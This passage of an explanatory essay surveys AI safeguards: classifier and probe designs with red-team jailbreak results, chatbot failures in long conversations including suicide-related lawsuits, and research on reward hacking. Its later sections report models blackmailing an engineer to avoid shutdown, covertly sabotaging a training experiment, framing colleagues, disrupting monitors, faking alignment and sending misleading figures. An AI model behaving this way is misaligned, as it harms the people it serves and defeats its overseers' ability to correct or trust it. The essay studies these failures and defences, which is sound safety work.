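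The first stage therefore also needs to read both the question and the answer. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) calculates that a service that reviewed answers only when the prompt looked at all risky would review 77.3% of the harmful answers and miss all 32 that followed prompts rated harmless. Anthropic's first stage reads the answer too, so it can catch harmful answers to prompts that look harmless. Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the cascade, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier.

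### Probes with smoothed scores

The next version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. At each token, the probe computes a weighted sum of the hidden states from all the model's layers:

z<sub>t</sub> = W · ψ<sub>t</sub> + b

Here ψ<sub>t</sub> is the list of hidden-state numbers, and training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*. The model has already computed the hidden states to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a mid-sized open model, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

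To keep one stray score from causing a false alarm, the researchers averaged the last 16 scores during training:

z̄<sub>t</sub> = (z<sub>t</sub> + z<sub>t−1</sub> + … + z<sub>t−15</sub>) / 16

If fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores 8, the average is −3.25, so the one high score doesn't trigger anything. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which requires storing only one number.

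The training labels caused another difficulty, because they apply to whole exchanges. Two answers may open with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turn harmful. Ordinary training would then label identical text harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and push the probe towards 50% on both. The researchers instead weighted the error at each token by the probe's own smoothed score:

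w<sub>t</sub> = exp(z̄<sub>t</sub>) / Σ<sub>s</sub> exp(z̄<sub>s</sub>)

If two positions score 3 and −3, the one scoring 3 gets 99.75% of the weight. The probe can therefore rate a harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as it detects the harm when it appears. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

In about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, roughly 1.4% of attacks got past the probe, slightly more than got past a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing either the smoothing or the weighting made the probe worse. The probe and the classifier together did better than either alone, apparently because they made different mistakes. However, the attacks were recorded, so nobody had adapted them to the probe.

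### The final system and its 1,700 hours of testing

In the final system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe follows every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a Haiku 4.5 classifier. The score that decides whether to refuse combines the two:

z<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 · z<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 · z<sub>classifier</sub>

The table compares the four systems, with the old design's running cost set to 100.

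| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Per million queries | Running cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. It also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those two rates aren't comparable. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals caused by the 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers, about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it was not statistically significant. The 0.05% comes from a month of traffic and a different set of classifiers. The paper's table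 gives a fairer comparison, a drop of about a third from 0.073% to 0.050%. The final system also refused slightly more often than the plain exchange classifier.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but if the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the old one, a split at least as favorable as 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the old system to one in the final system would still occur about 15% of the time. Under the same assumption, the probability that all four universal jailbreaks would be found in the old system is (695/893)<sup>4</sup>, or 37%. The testing gives no sign that the final system, which uses much less compute, is easier to break than the old one, but there was too little testing to establish that it is harder to break.

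Together, the three systems that read whole exchanges had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If the underlying rates were equal, a split this favourable would occur only about 4.5% of the time. This is better evidence that Anthropic's defences improved, but no better as evidence about the wider view, because the later systems also had newer classifiers, their testers had different rewards, and four of the eight questions were new.

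Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the final system, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because they also missed jailbreaks in the two-stage cascade. None of them found a method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the cascade, yet experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues do not report experts finding any for the final system.

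A classifier can also flag an answer correctly and still fail to prevent harm. During the bounty programme for the first prototype, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to depend on a software error that delivered up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. The fault was in the wider system, so improving the classifier would not have fixed it.

### What one exchange cannot show

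Building a weapon takes many steps, so the harm Anthropic wants to prevent is larger than any exchange. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to explain why blocking individual exchanges can still help. Suppose a novice succeeds at a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. The best tester's results suggest a 60% chance of the first kind of answer and a 40% chance of the second, so the chance of success per step is:

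0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over 20 steps, the chance of completing the project falls from 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%, to 0.77<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.5%. The model assumes that steps are independent, but Sharma and colleagues point out that a real user could recover from some errors by asking again. It also assumes that the classifiers interfere with every step. If someone divides a project into harmless questions, perhaps across many accounts, there is nothing for an exchange classifier to flag.

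An exchange also cannot show who is asking. Companies hire security specialists to break into their systems, and a specialist may need the same answer as a criminal. Anthropic writes in a 2026 description of the safeguards on its Fable 5 model that the two cases differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A user can claim to have permission, but the claim is just more text in the prompt. Anthropic therefore aims to block such high-risk requests for everyone until it has better ways to restrict access to users it knows are legitimate.

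This policy burdens legitimate users. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a retrained classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic likewise accepted many false alarms for biology and sent blocked questions to a less capable model.

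Anthropic has since added a check that covers the whole conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the conversation's safety after each of its responses and gives the conversation a priority for human review. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Those figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't show how much misuse both miss. But since June 2026 the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

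## Chatbot safeguards in long conversations

A classifier can recognise and block an answer that gives weapon instructions. But some of the harm that chatbots do to their own users involves no such answer, so a safeguard that judges one message at a time may have nothing to block. For example, a lonely user comes to depend on the chatbot, an odd idea hardens into a delusion, or a crisis gets worse over weeks. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) points out that "I'll always be here" can sound like a promise, and argues that long-term comfort can create dependence without any single obvious violation.

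### OpenAI's statement and the Raine case

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) describes ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress. OpenAI had trained the model to respond with empathy, withhold self-harm instructions and point people to crisis lines. Classifiers blocked answers that broke the rules, and ChatGPT suggested taking a break in very long sessions. OpenAI wrote that these safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly recommend a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, then break its own rules many messages later. OpenAI didn't say how often this happened or how many messages it took.

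The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI the same day. Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, and he died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. In their *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the law firm Edelson PC, his parents allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image and flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They allege that the flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, but that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. They also allege that a photograph Adam sent on the day he died scored 0% for self-harm, despite months of earlier messages on the subject.

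OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also said he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

Both sides' numbers could be right. A chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still do harm in the messages in between, so a count of recommendations doesn't show whether the conversation was getting better or worse.

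### The suits of 2026

Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) lists claims of product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. British Columbia sued in September. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own state's courts. These eight suits are not independent. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated, share counsel and use large identical passages.

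Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they also allege ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about the product's safety. The states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. Much of their case concerns how ChatGPT builds trust over time, which no one could prove or disprove from a single answer.

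OpenAI replied that it has parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users that many competitors lack, but conceded that "no system can be perfect" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the allegations may all concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous, and in October the watchdog group Common Sense Media said that some of the teen version's protections didn't work as intended.

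Dozens of private suits are also under way. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more on 16 October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. These suits contain allegations for the courts to consider, not findings against the company, as Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* stresses about the state cases.

### A narrow view, a changing model and an unanswered flag

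A long conversation can go wrong in at least three ways, which need different repairs.

One is that the classifier receives too little of the conversation. A question about how to find a new home for a dog is routine on its own, but it could be a warning sign from someone who has written for weeks about wanting to die. The words are the same in both cases, so this is a level mismatch, and the fix is to give the classifier more of the conversation. The photograph in the Raine case may be another example, although a better image classifier might have recognised the danger without any context.

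The chatbot itself may also change as the conversation grows, which is the fault OpenAI described. Language models adapt to patterns in the text they are given, including their own earlier replies. After two hundred agreeable replies, another agreeable reply is the most likely continuation, just as a harmful opening makes a harmful ending more likely. The model reads the earlier messages each time it replies, so the safeguard is at the right level but weak. The repair is to train and test the model on long conversations. The model loses access to earlier messages when the user starts a new chat or the text exceeds what it can process at once. This creates a mismatch of view unless the product has saved the relevant facts.

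In the third case, the classifier correctly flags a conversation, but no person has the job of reading the flag and no software changes what the chatbot does next. This is a failure of the whole system, so better detection wouldn't fix it. In August 2025, OpenAI described a small team that reviewed conversations in which users planned to harm others, and that could ban accounts or refer imminent threats to the police. It described no such team for self-harm, and said it wasn't referring those cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

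If the figures in the Raine complaint are correct, caution about weak evidence can't fully explain the lack of action. About half of the 377 flags had scores of 50% or less, and a company might reasonably ignore those. But a rule that responded only to scores above 90% would still have triggered 23 times. A weekly count could also have prompted action, if it was tied to a response, when flags rose from two or three a week to more than 20. It would not have needed a classifier that could read a whole conversation.

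### Measurements of safety against length

Developers used to test safety mostly with single prompts. In OpenAI test results cited in the Raine complaint, GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, scored 100% on single prompts about self-harm instructions but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The two tests probably differed in their prompts as well as their length, so the gap only roughly measures the effect of length.

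In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) kept the harmful request fixed and varied the length of the conversation. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing for forbidden information, either medical advice or instructions for building a weapon. For short conversations, they generated two alternatives at every turn and followed every branch up to the model's sixth reply. For long ones, they followed 2,500 separate conversations per model and request, up to the 51st reply. A classifier labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

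| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | At sixth reply | At 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In every row, two thirds to three quarters of the fall had happened by the sixth reply. A six-turn test would therefore have caught most of the problem, while a single-prompt test would have caught almost none of it. The simulated user's messages tended to become milder later in the conversations, while the model's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the accumulated history mattered as well as the latest message, although a mildly worded message can still pursue a harmful goal. The experiment covers only two requests and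 three fairly small open models, and it simulates an attacker rather than a person in distress.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took chatbot transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots and cut them into windows of up to 20 messages. At each of the user's messages, they had a newer model write the next reply and another model judge it. When they preceded the window with 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after the user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

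Part of that rise could occur because the extra messages contain more bad replies for the model to copy. The researchers therefore adjusted for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Each additional 100 messages still raised delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, by about 4 percentage points and lowered the discouragement of harm by about 4 points. The added messages had no clear effect on sycophancy or on helping with harm. The choice of model had a larger effect than the added messages. With the same short windows, GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour in 50.3% of its replies and the newer GPT-5.4 in 15.6%.

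The researchers selected conversations that had gone badly, so these rates don't show how often ordinary users get such replies. The automated judge matched human annotators only 78% of the time. Most of the earlier replies came from GPT-4o, so the newer models were continuing conversations that might not have gone badly if those models had written every reply.

Longer conversations make some models less safe, but not all. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with the same prompts after 0, 50 or 116 turns of one conversation, in which a researcher played a man who came to believe that reality was a computer simulation. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to become less safe as the history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly, using the additional evidence that the man was unwell. The study used only one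 conversation, but it supports treating a model that becomes less safe as a weak safeguard, since other models did better with the same text.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of nine chatbots with simulated users. Concerning behaviour also rose over these shorter conversations of up to ten turns, most steeply when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. The experiment ended a conversation once the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had clearly failed, so many conversations finished on a bad reply, and this rule may explain some of the rise.

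A model can also recognise a crisis and do little about it. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a simulated user sliding into psychosis. Four psychology students rated the replies. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently treated the messages as a clinical problem from day 21, but it never advised the user to step away from the chatbot. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never treated the messages as a clinical problem. The experiment shows how late each model recognised the crisis and what it then did, but it can't isolate the effect of conversation length because the messages also became more alarming every day. Each model had only one run.

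### Judging whole conversations and histories

OpenAI first reported progress with the model itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company said an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, challenging conversations.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes two further changes. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use earlier warning signs already in its context when it interprets a later request. It also added *safety summaries*, short factual notes that a separate model writes about a user's earlier conversations, so that ChatGPT can consider warning signs from previous chats. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, currently self-harm and harm to others.

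In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. Across separate conversations, they improved by 39% for GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates. Since a rate can't exceed 100%, the starting rate in single conversations was at most about 67% if it rose by half, or 50% if OpenAI meant percentage points. The tests used deliberately difficult cases, which may be why the starting rate was so far below the 95% that OpenAI had reported earlier.

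Anthropic has Claude assess the whole conversation after each response, as part of its search for misuse. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model amplified delusional language less after receiving a running score of how delusional the conversation had become. The score summarized text the model could already read, so the improvement must have come from drawing its attention to the pattern.

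OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that flagged activity can go to detailed human review or be dismissed as low risk, and that the company may ban accounts, contact other people in some sensitive cases, or refer a case to the police. This makes somebody responsible for acting on at least some flags, but the document doesn't show how many flags reviewers read or how quickly.

### False alarms and privacy

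A monitor that judges whole conversations can still produce mostly false alarms, because the signs it is meant to detect are rare. Nicholls and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of possible psychosis or mania, which is 700 in every million. Suppose a monitor flagged 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 630 correctly and about 9,990 wrongly, so only about 6% of the flags would be right. At five minutes per flag, checking them would take about 22 full-time reviewers.

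An automatic response needs fewer people, but it can also be wrong. In the experiment by Sterna and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 started treating the user's experiences as a clinical problem on day 3 and told the user to stop talking to it. Sterna and colleagues class this as premature medicalisation. A tired and stressed person may not welcome that from a chatbot, and it is unclear whether withdrawing helps someone who really is ill. Instead of withdrawing, the safer models that Nicholls and colleagues tested often used the user's existing relationship with the chatbot to persuade him to accept help. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the 30-day conversation on the last day, using a feature that Anthropic had introduced for the model's welfare, not the user's.

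Any safeguard that judges a conversation's history has to store or reread it, and these conversations contain some of the most private things people write. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death* cites Shelby Rowe, a suicide-prevention expert, who warned that human moderation would raise privacy concerns. Users who expect a stranger to read the conversation, or the police to arrive, may stop mentioning suicide, leaving safeguards with nothing to detect.

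Safety summaries are a compromise that keeps a few facts instead of whole transcripts, but a mistaken summary can affect every later conversation in which ChatGPT uses it. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without the summaries. This suggests that most people won't notice them, but it doesn't show what happens to the few whose summaries are wrong.

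## Safety training on chat, tested on agents

Most refusal training happens in chat, where a model can do harm only by writing something, while an agent can also send an email or delete a file. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that almost all of the Claude 4 models' training against harmful behaviour consisted of chats without tools. That had worked for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat. But when Claude 4 models acted as agents in fictional tests, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues now think this happened largely because the training did not adequately cover agents using tools.

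### A model that learns to cheat

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in training without doing what the score should measure. For example, a developer might run a model's program against tests and reward the model if it passes. The model can earn the reward by writing a correct program, or by making the program exit with the code for "success" before the tests check anything. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, so a model that finds this trick will use it more and more.

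MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model knowledge of some hacks, either by describing them in its prompt or by training it on made-up articles and blog posts about them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training. Once it had learned to hack, they tested how it behaved in other situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe this pipeline and partly repeat it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

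The model also misbehaved in tests unrelated to its coding tasks, where it sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developer's aims. This is a case of *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely. In the original example, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recall in *Conditional misalignment*, models that learned to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspect that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with misalignment in general, so that rewarding cheating also strengthens misalignment.

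### Chat training that repaired the chat behaviour

MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the hacking model standard safety training on chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on agent tests. For example, if the model had misbehaved in 30% of runs before the safety training, it could still misbehave in up to 21% afterwards.

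MacDiarmid and colleagues call this *context-dependent misalignment*. A developer who tested the model only in chat would have concluded that the training had worked.

Dubiński and colleagues show that even within chat, the format can change how often a model gives misaligned answers. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat, then asked it general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When a system prompt told it to answer the same questions as a piece of Python text, a format that resembled the insecure code in its training data, 22.3% were misaligned.

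They also trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of good chat, which is closer to what Anthropic did. The coding format raised the rate about tenfold, but only to 0.41%. Chat training had repaired nearly everything, so the 70% from Anthropic's experiment is not a general rule for how much survives.

### Three remedies

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that worked. One is to prevent the model from hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a later experiment, found no rise in misalignment in training runs where the model never learned to hack. This remedy depends on the developer finding the loopholes before the model does.

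Another is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable in this task. The model still learns to hack, but it no longer learns to do something it treats as wrong. This reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using it in training Claude.

Inoculation may leave some misalignment that reappears in response to a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 generate wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them, then trained it on those answers with the same prompt. The model behaved well without the prompt, but with it, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Training on another model's wrong answers raised this to 21.6%. Including written-out reasoning in the training data lowered the rate, from 6.3% to 3.1% in the case of the open model DeepSeek-V3.1. These experiments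 trained models to imitate example answers, whereas Anthropic used reinforcement learning, so the results don't contradict Anthropic's figure. They do suggest testing an inoculated model with prompts that resemble the inoculation.

The remaining remedy is to vary the safety training more, especially by adding agent scenarios. This addresses the gap most directly because the model practises safe behaviour in the settings where it had failed. The training also has to include harmless tasks, or the model may learn to avoid tools. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes one method, AgentAlign, that combines refusals of harmful agent requests with complete runs in which an agent uses its tools properly. Another method trains agents in a sandbox to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user before taking sensitive actions.

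### Does the remedy only teach the test?

If the new training scenarios resemble the tests, a better score may only show that the model has learned how to behave in such scenarios. The best evidence on this comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it took a harmful option in three agent tests. The tests gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

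| Extra training | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | About 3% |
| A larger set of these reasoned replies | About 1% |
| Chats advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same chats without a final rewriting of the replies | 19% |

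The objection was largely right about test-like scenarios. Training on them improved test scores but not the results of separate audits that covered other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such scenarios. This kind of training can therefore leave a developer worse informed, because it reduces failures on the tests while most of the misbehavior remains.

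But the best results came from chat data. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma, the model has no tools, and its reply explains what would be right and why. Three million tokens of this had the same effect as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and produced the model that did best in the audits. Rewriting the replies to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude reduced the failure rate from 19% to about 1%. So chat training can improve an agent's behaviour. The older chat training seems to have failed because it taught Claude too little about the choices an agent faces.

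Varying the format of the training chats also helps. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to ordinary safety-training chats, agent behaviour improved slightly faster, even though the tools were no use for the task. They don't claim that any of these methods would stop a model from learning to hack when its training rewards hacking.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that training four models on aligned examples raised misalignment on the subject those examples covered. For Llama-3.2-3B, training on privacy examples raised the misalignment rate on privacy questions to 31.2%. Because the effect was mostly limited to that subject, a general safety test could easily miss it.

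### Replications with open models

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the first part of Anthropic's experiment with four open models. They trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing three hacks, then on ordinary instructions, and finally on coding problems vulnerable to those hacks. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows how often the hacking models misbehaved.

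| Model and run | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The results behind the averages are uneven. In the first run, framing a colleague accounts for 10.8 (65/6) of the 12.8 points. Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison models on the same problems with the hacks disabled. Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than its comparison model, but the difference was less certain for Olmo 7B because its comparison model had also become somewhat misaligned. The documents raised Olmo 32B's misalignment before any training on coding problems, an effect Anthropic had not seen.

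In another version, the prompt included a description of the hacks and a request not to use them. All four models still learned to hack under most training settings, but GPT-OSS-120B barely became more misaligned. Inoculation prompting gave unclear results, and on two tests misalignment was highest with inoculation prompts. The pipeline included no safety training in chat after the coding problems, so the results support the link between hacking and misalignment in some models but don't test the split between behavior in chat and behavior as agents.

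Models can also learn to hack with almost no wider misalignment. In 2026, the open models GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 learned to hack a more varied set of coding tasks without being given any documents about hacks. They also hacked some new tasks, but scored about zero on nearly all tests of wider misbehaviour. Both models can still become misaligned when trained directly on bad examples. They may have learned a collection of coding tricks without linking them to a bad character.

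*Shallow Beliefs* again found that misalignment rose clearly once models began to hack, and that inoculation prompting reduced it to near the level seen in models that never hacked. Overall, the evidence shows that reward hacking can cause wider misalignment, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and how it learns to hack.

### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

Models that have never learned to hack can also behave differently in chat and with tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models 384 harmful requests in matched versions, as plain chat and with tools available. Fixed rules decided whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it asked for protected data or claimed to skip a required approval. Their main measure counts only requests that the model had refused in chat:

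Δ = (refused in chat and unsafe with tools) / (refused in chat)

Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Refused in chat | Of these, unsafe with tools | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 289 | 150 | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 167 | 48 | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 292 | 67 | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 243 | 32 | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 256 | 25 | 9.8% |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals carried over to tools much less often. Command R's figure is low partly because it often didn't use tools at all, calling one for only 40% of harmless requests. The prompts with tools were also worded differently, because they asked for specific tools, so the gap reflects the effect of tools and wording together.

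Gupta and colleagues also looked for a refusal signal in the models' hidden states. With tools available, it was weaker in four of the five models, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86. Restoring the signal to its chat level in Qwen prevented 24% of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. Of the calls it still made, 89% were unsafe. The refusal signal seems to affect whether a model calls a tool much more than whether the call is safe.

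Stronger models show a similar split within a single run, refusing in text after attempting a forbidden tool call. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models of early 2026 in regulated fields such as finance and education. When a system prompt encouraged GPT-5.2 to use its tools, it refused in its final message in 266 runs, but it had already attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 7.2% of its refusals. In most of the fields, any call to a tool that held sensitive data counted as forbidden, so some of these models may have looked at the data and then declined to pass it on. That is better than a leak, but the refusal comes too late to stop the agent from opening a patient's file, for example.

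A system prompt that told GPT-5.2 to check whether each action was authorised raised the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden action from 31% to 73%.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a small experiment in which training on plain-text refusals also reduced harmful tool use for three combinations of model and training recipe, without harming the ordinary behaviour tested. The same recipe made two other models stop using tools for harmless requests, and another began repeating the tokens that start a tool call. Developers therefore have to measure whether chat training transfers to tool use for each model.

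### Knowing a risk and avoiding it

An agent may act unsafely because it doesn't know an action is dangerous, or because it doesn't use what it knows. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, distinguished these causes using 328 agent runs that had gone wrong in a simulated environment. They first asked the model whether each risky action was risky when described in general terms, for example as deleting files without checking whether they mattered. They then showed the model the run itself and asked the same question. Finally, they put the model in the agent's place just before the risky action and let it continue.

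They also tested two aids, a set of safety instructions and a *verifier*. The verifier is a second copy of the same model that reads the run so far and the proposed action, restates them in general terms and criticises anything risky. The agent then proposes a new action. The table shows the share of cases each model passed.

| Model | Knows the risk | Recognises it in a run | Acts safely | With safety instructions | With the verifier |
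|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

The gap between the first and third columns is probably smaller than it looks. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% in the first two columns, while behavior counted as safe only if another model gave it the top safety score. The cases also came from runs that had already gone wrong, so the third column greatly overstates how often these agents would act unsafely in ordinary work.

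Across the eight models tested with the verifier, the average share of safe actions rose from 14% to 69%, compared with 45% for safety instructions alone. The verifier was the same model as the agent, so the agent already had the knowledge the verifier used but had not applied it while working on the task. Helpfulness stayed about the same as with safety instructions, so the verifier didn't work simply by blocking everything.

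These models are old now, but newer ones can also recognise a problem and go ahead anyway. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated company founder who asks GPT-5.5 to help wind up a start-up. In one run, the model sent investors a misleading figure and later removed the record of a payment to the founder. In another run, it noticed the figure was misleading and refused to send it.

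Gemini 3.1 Pro acted more deliberately. It objected to a training experiment it was supposed to run, reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, and secretly made the experiment ineffective. It committed this kind of covert sabotage in 11 of its 20 runs. Ten of the other eleven models never did so in a combined 200 runs, and the eleventh did it once. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so the rates are weak evidence about normal use. The two cases still need different fixes. A reminder or a verifier may help an agent that overlooks a risk, but an agent that understands the objection and hides its action needs different training as well as outside checks.

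### Why a wider view would not repair the model

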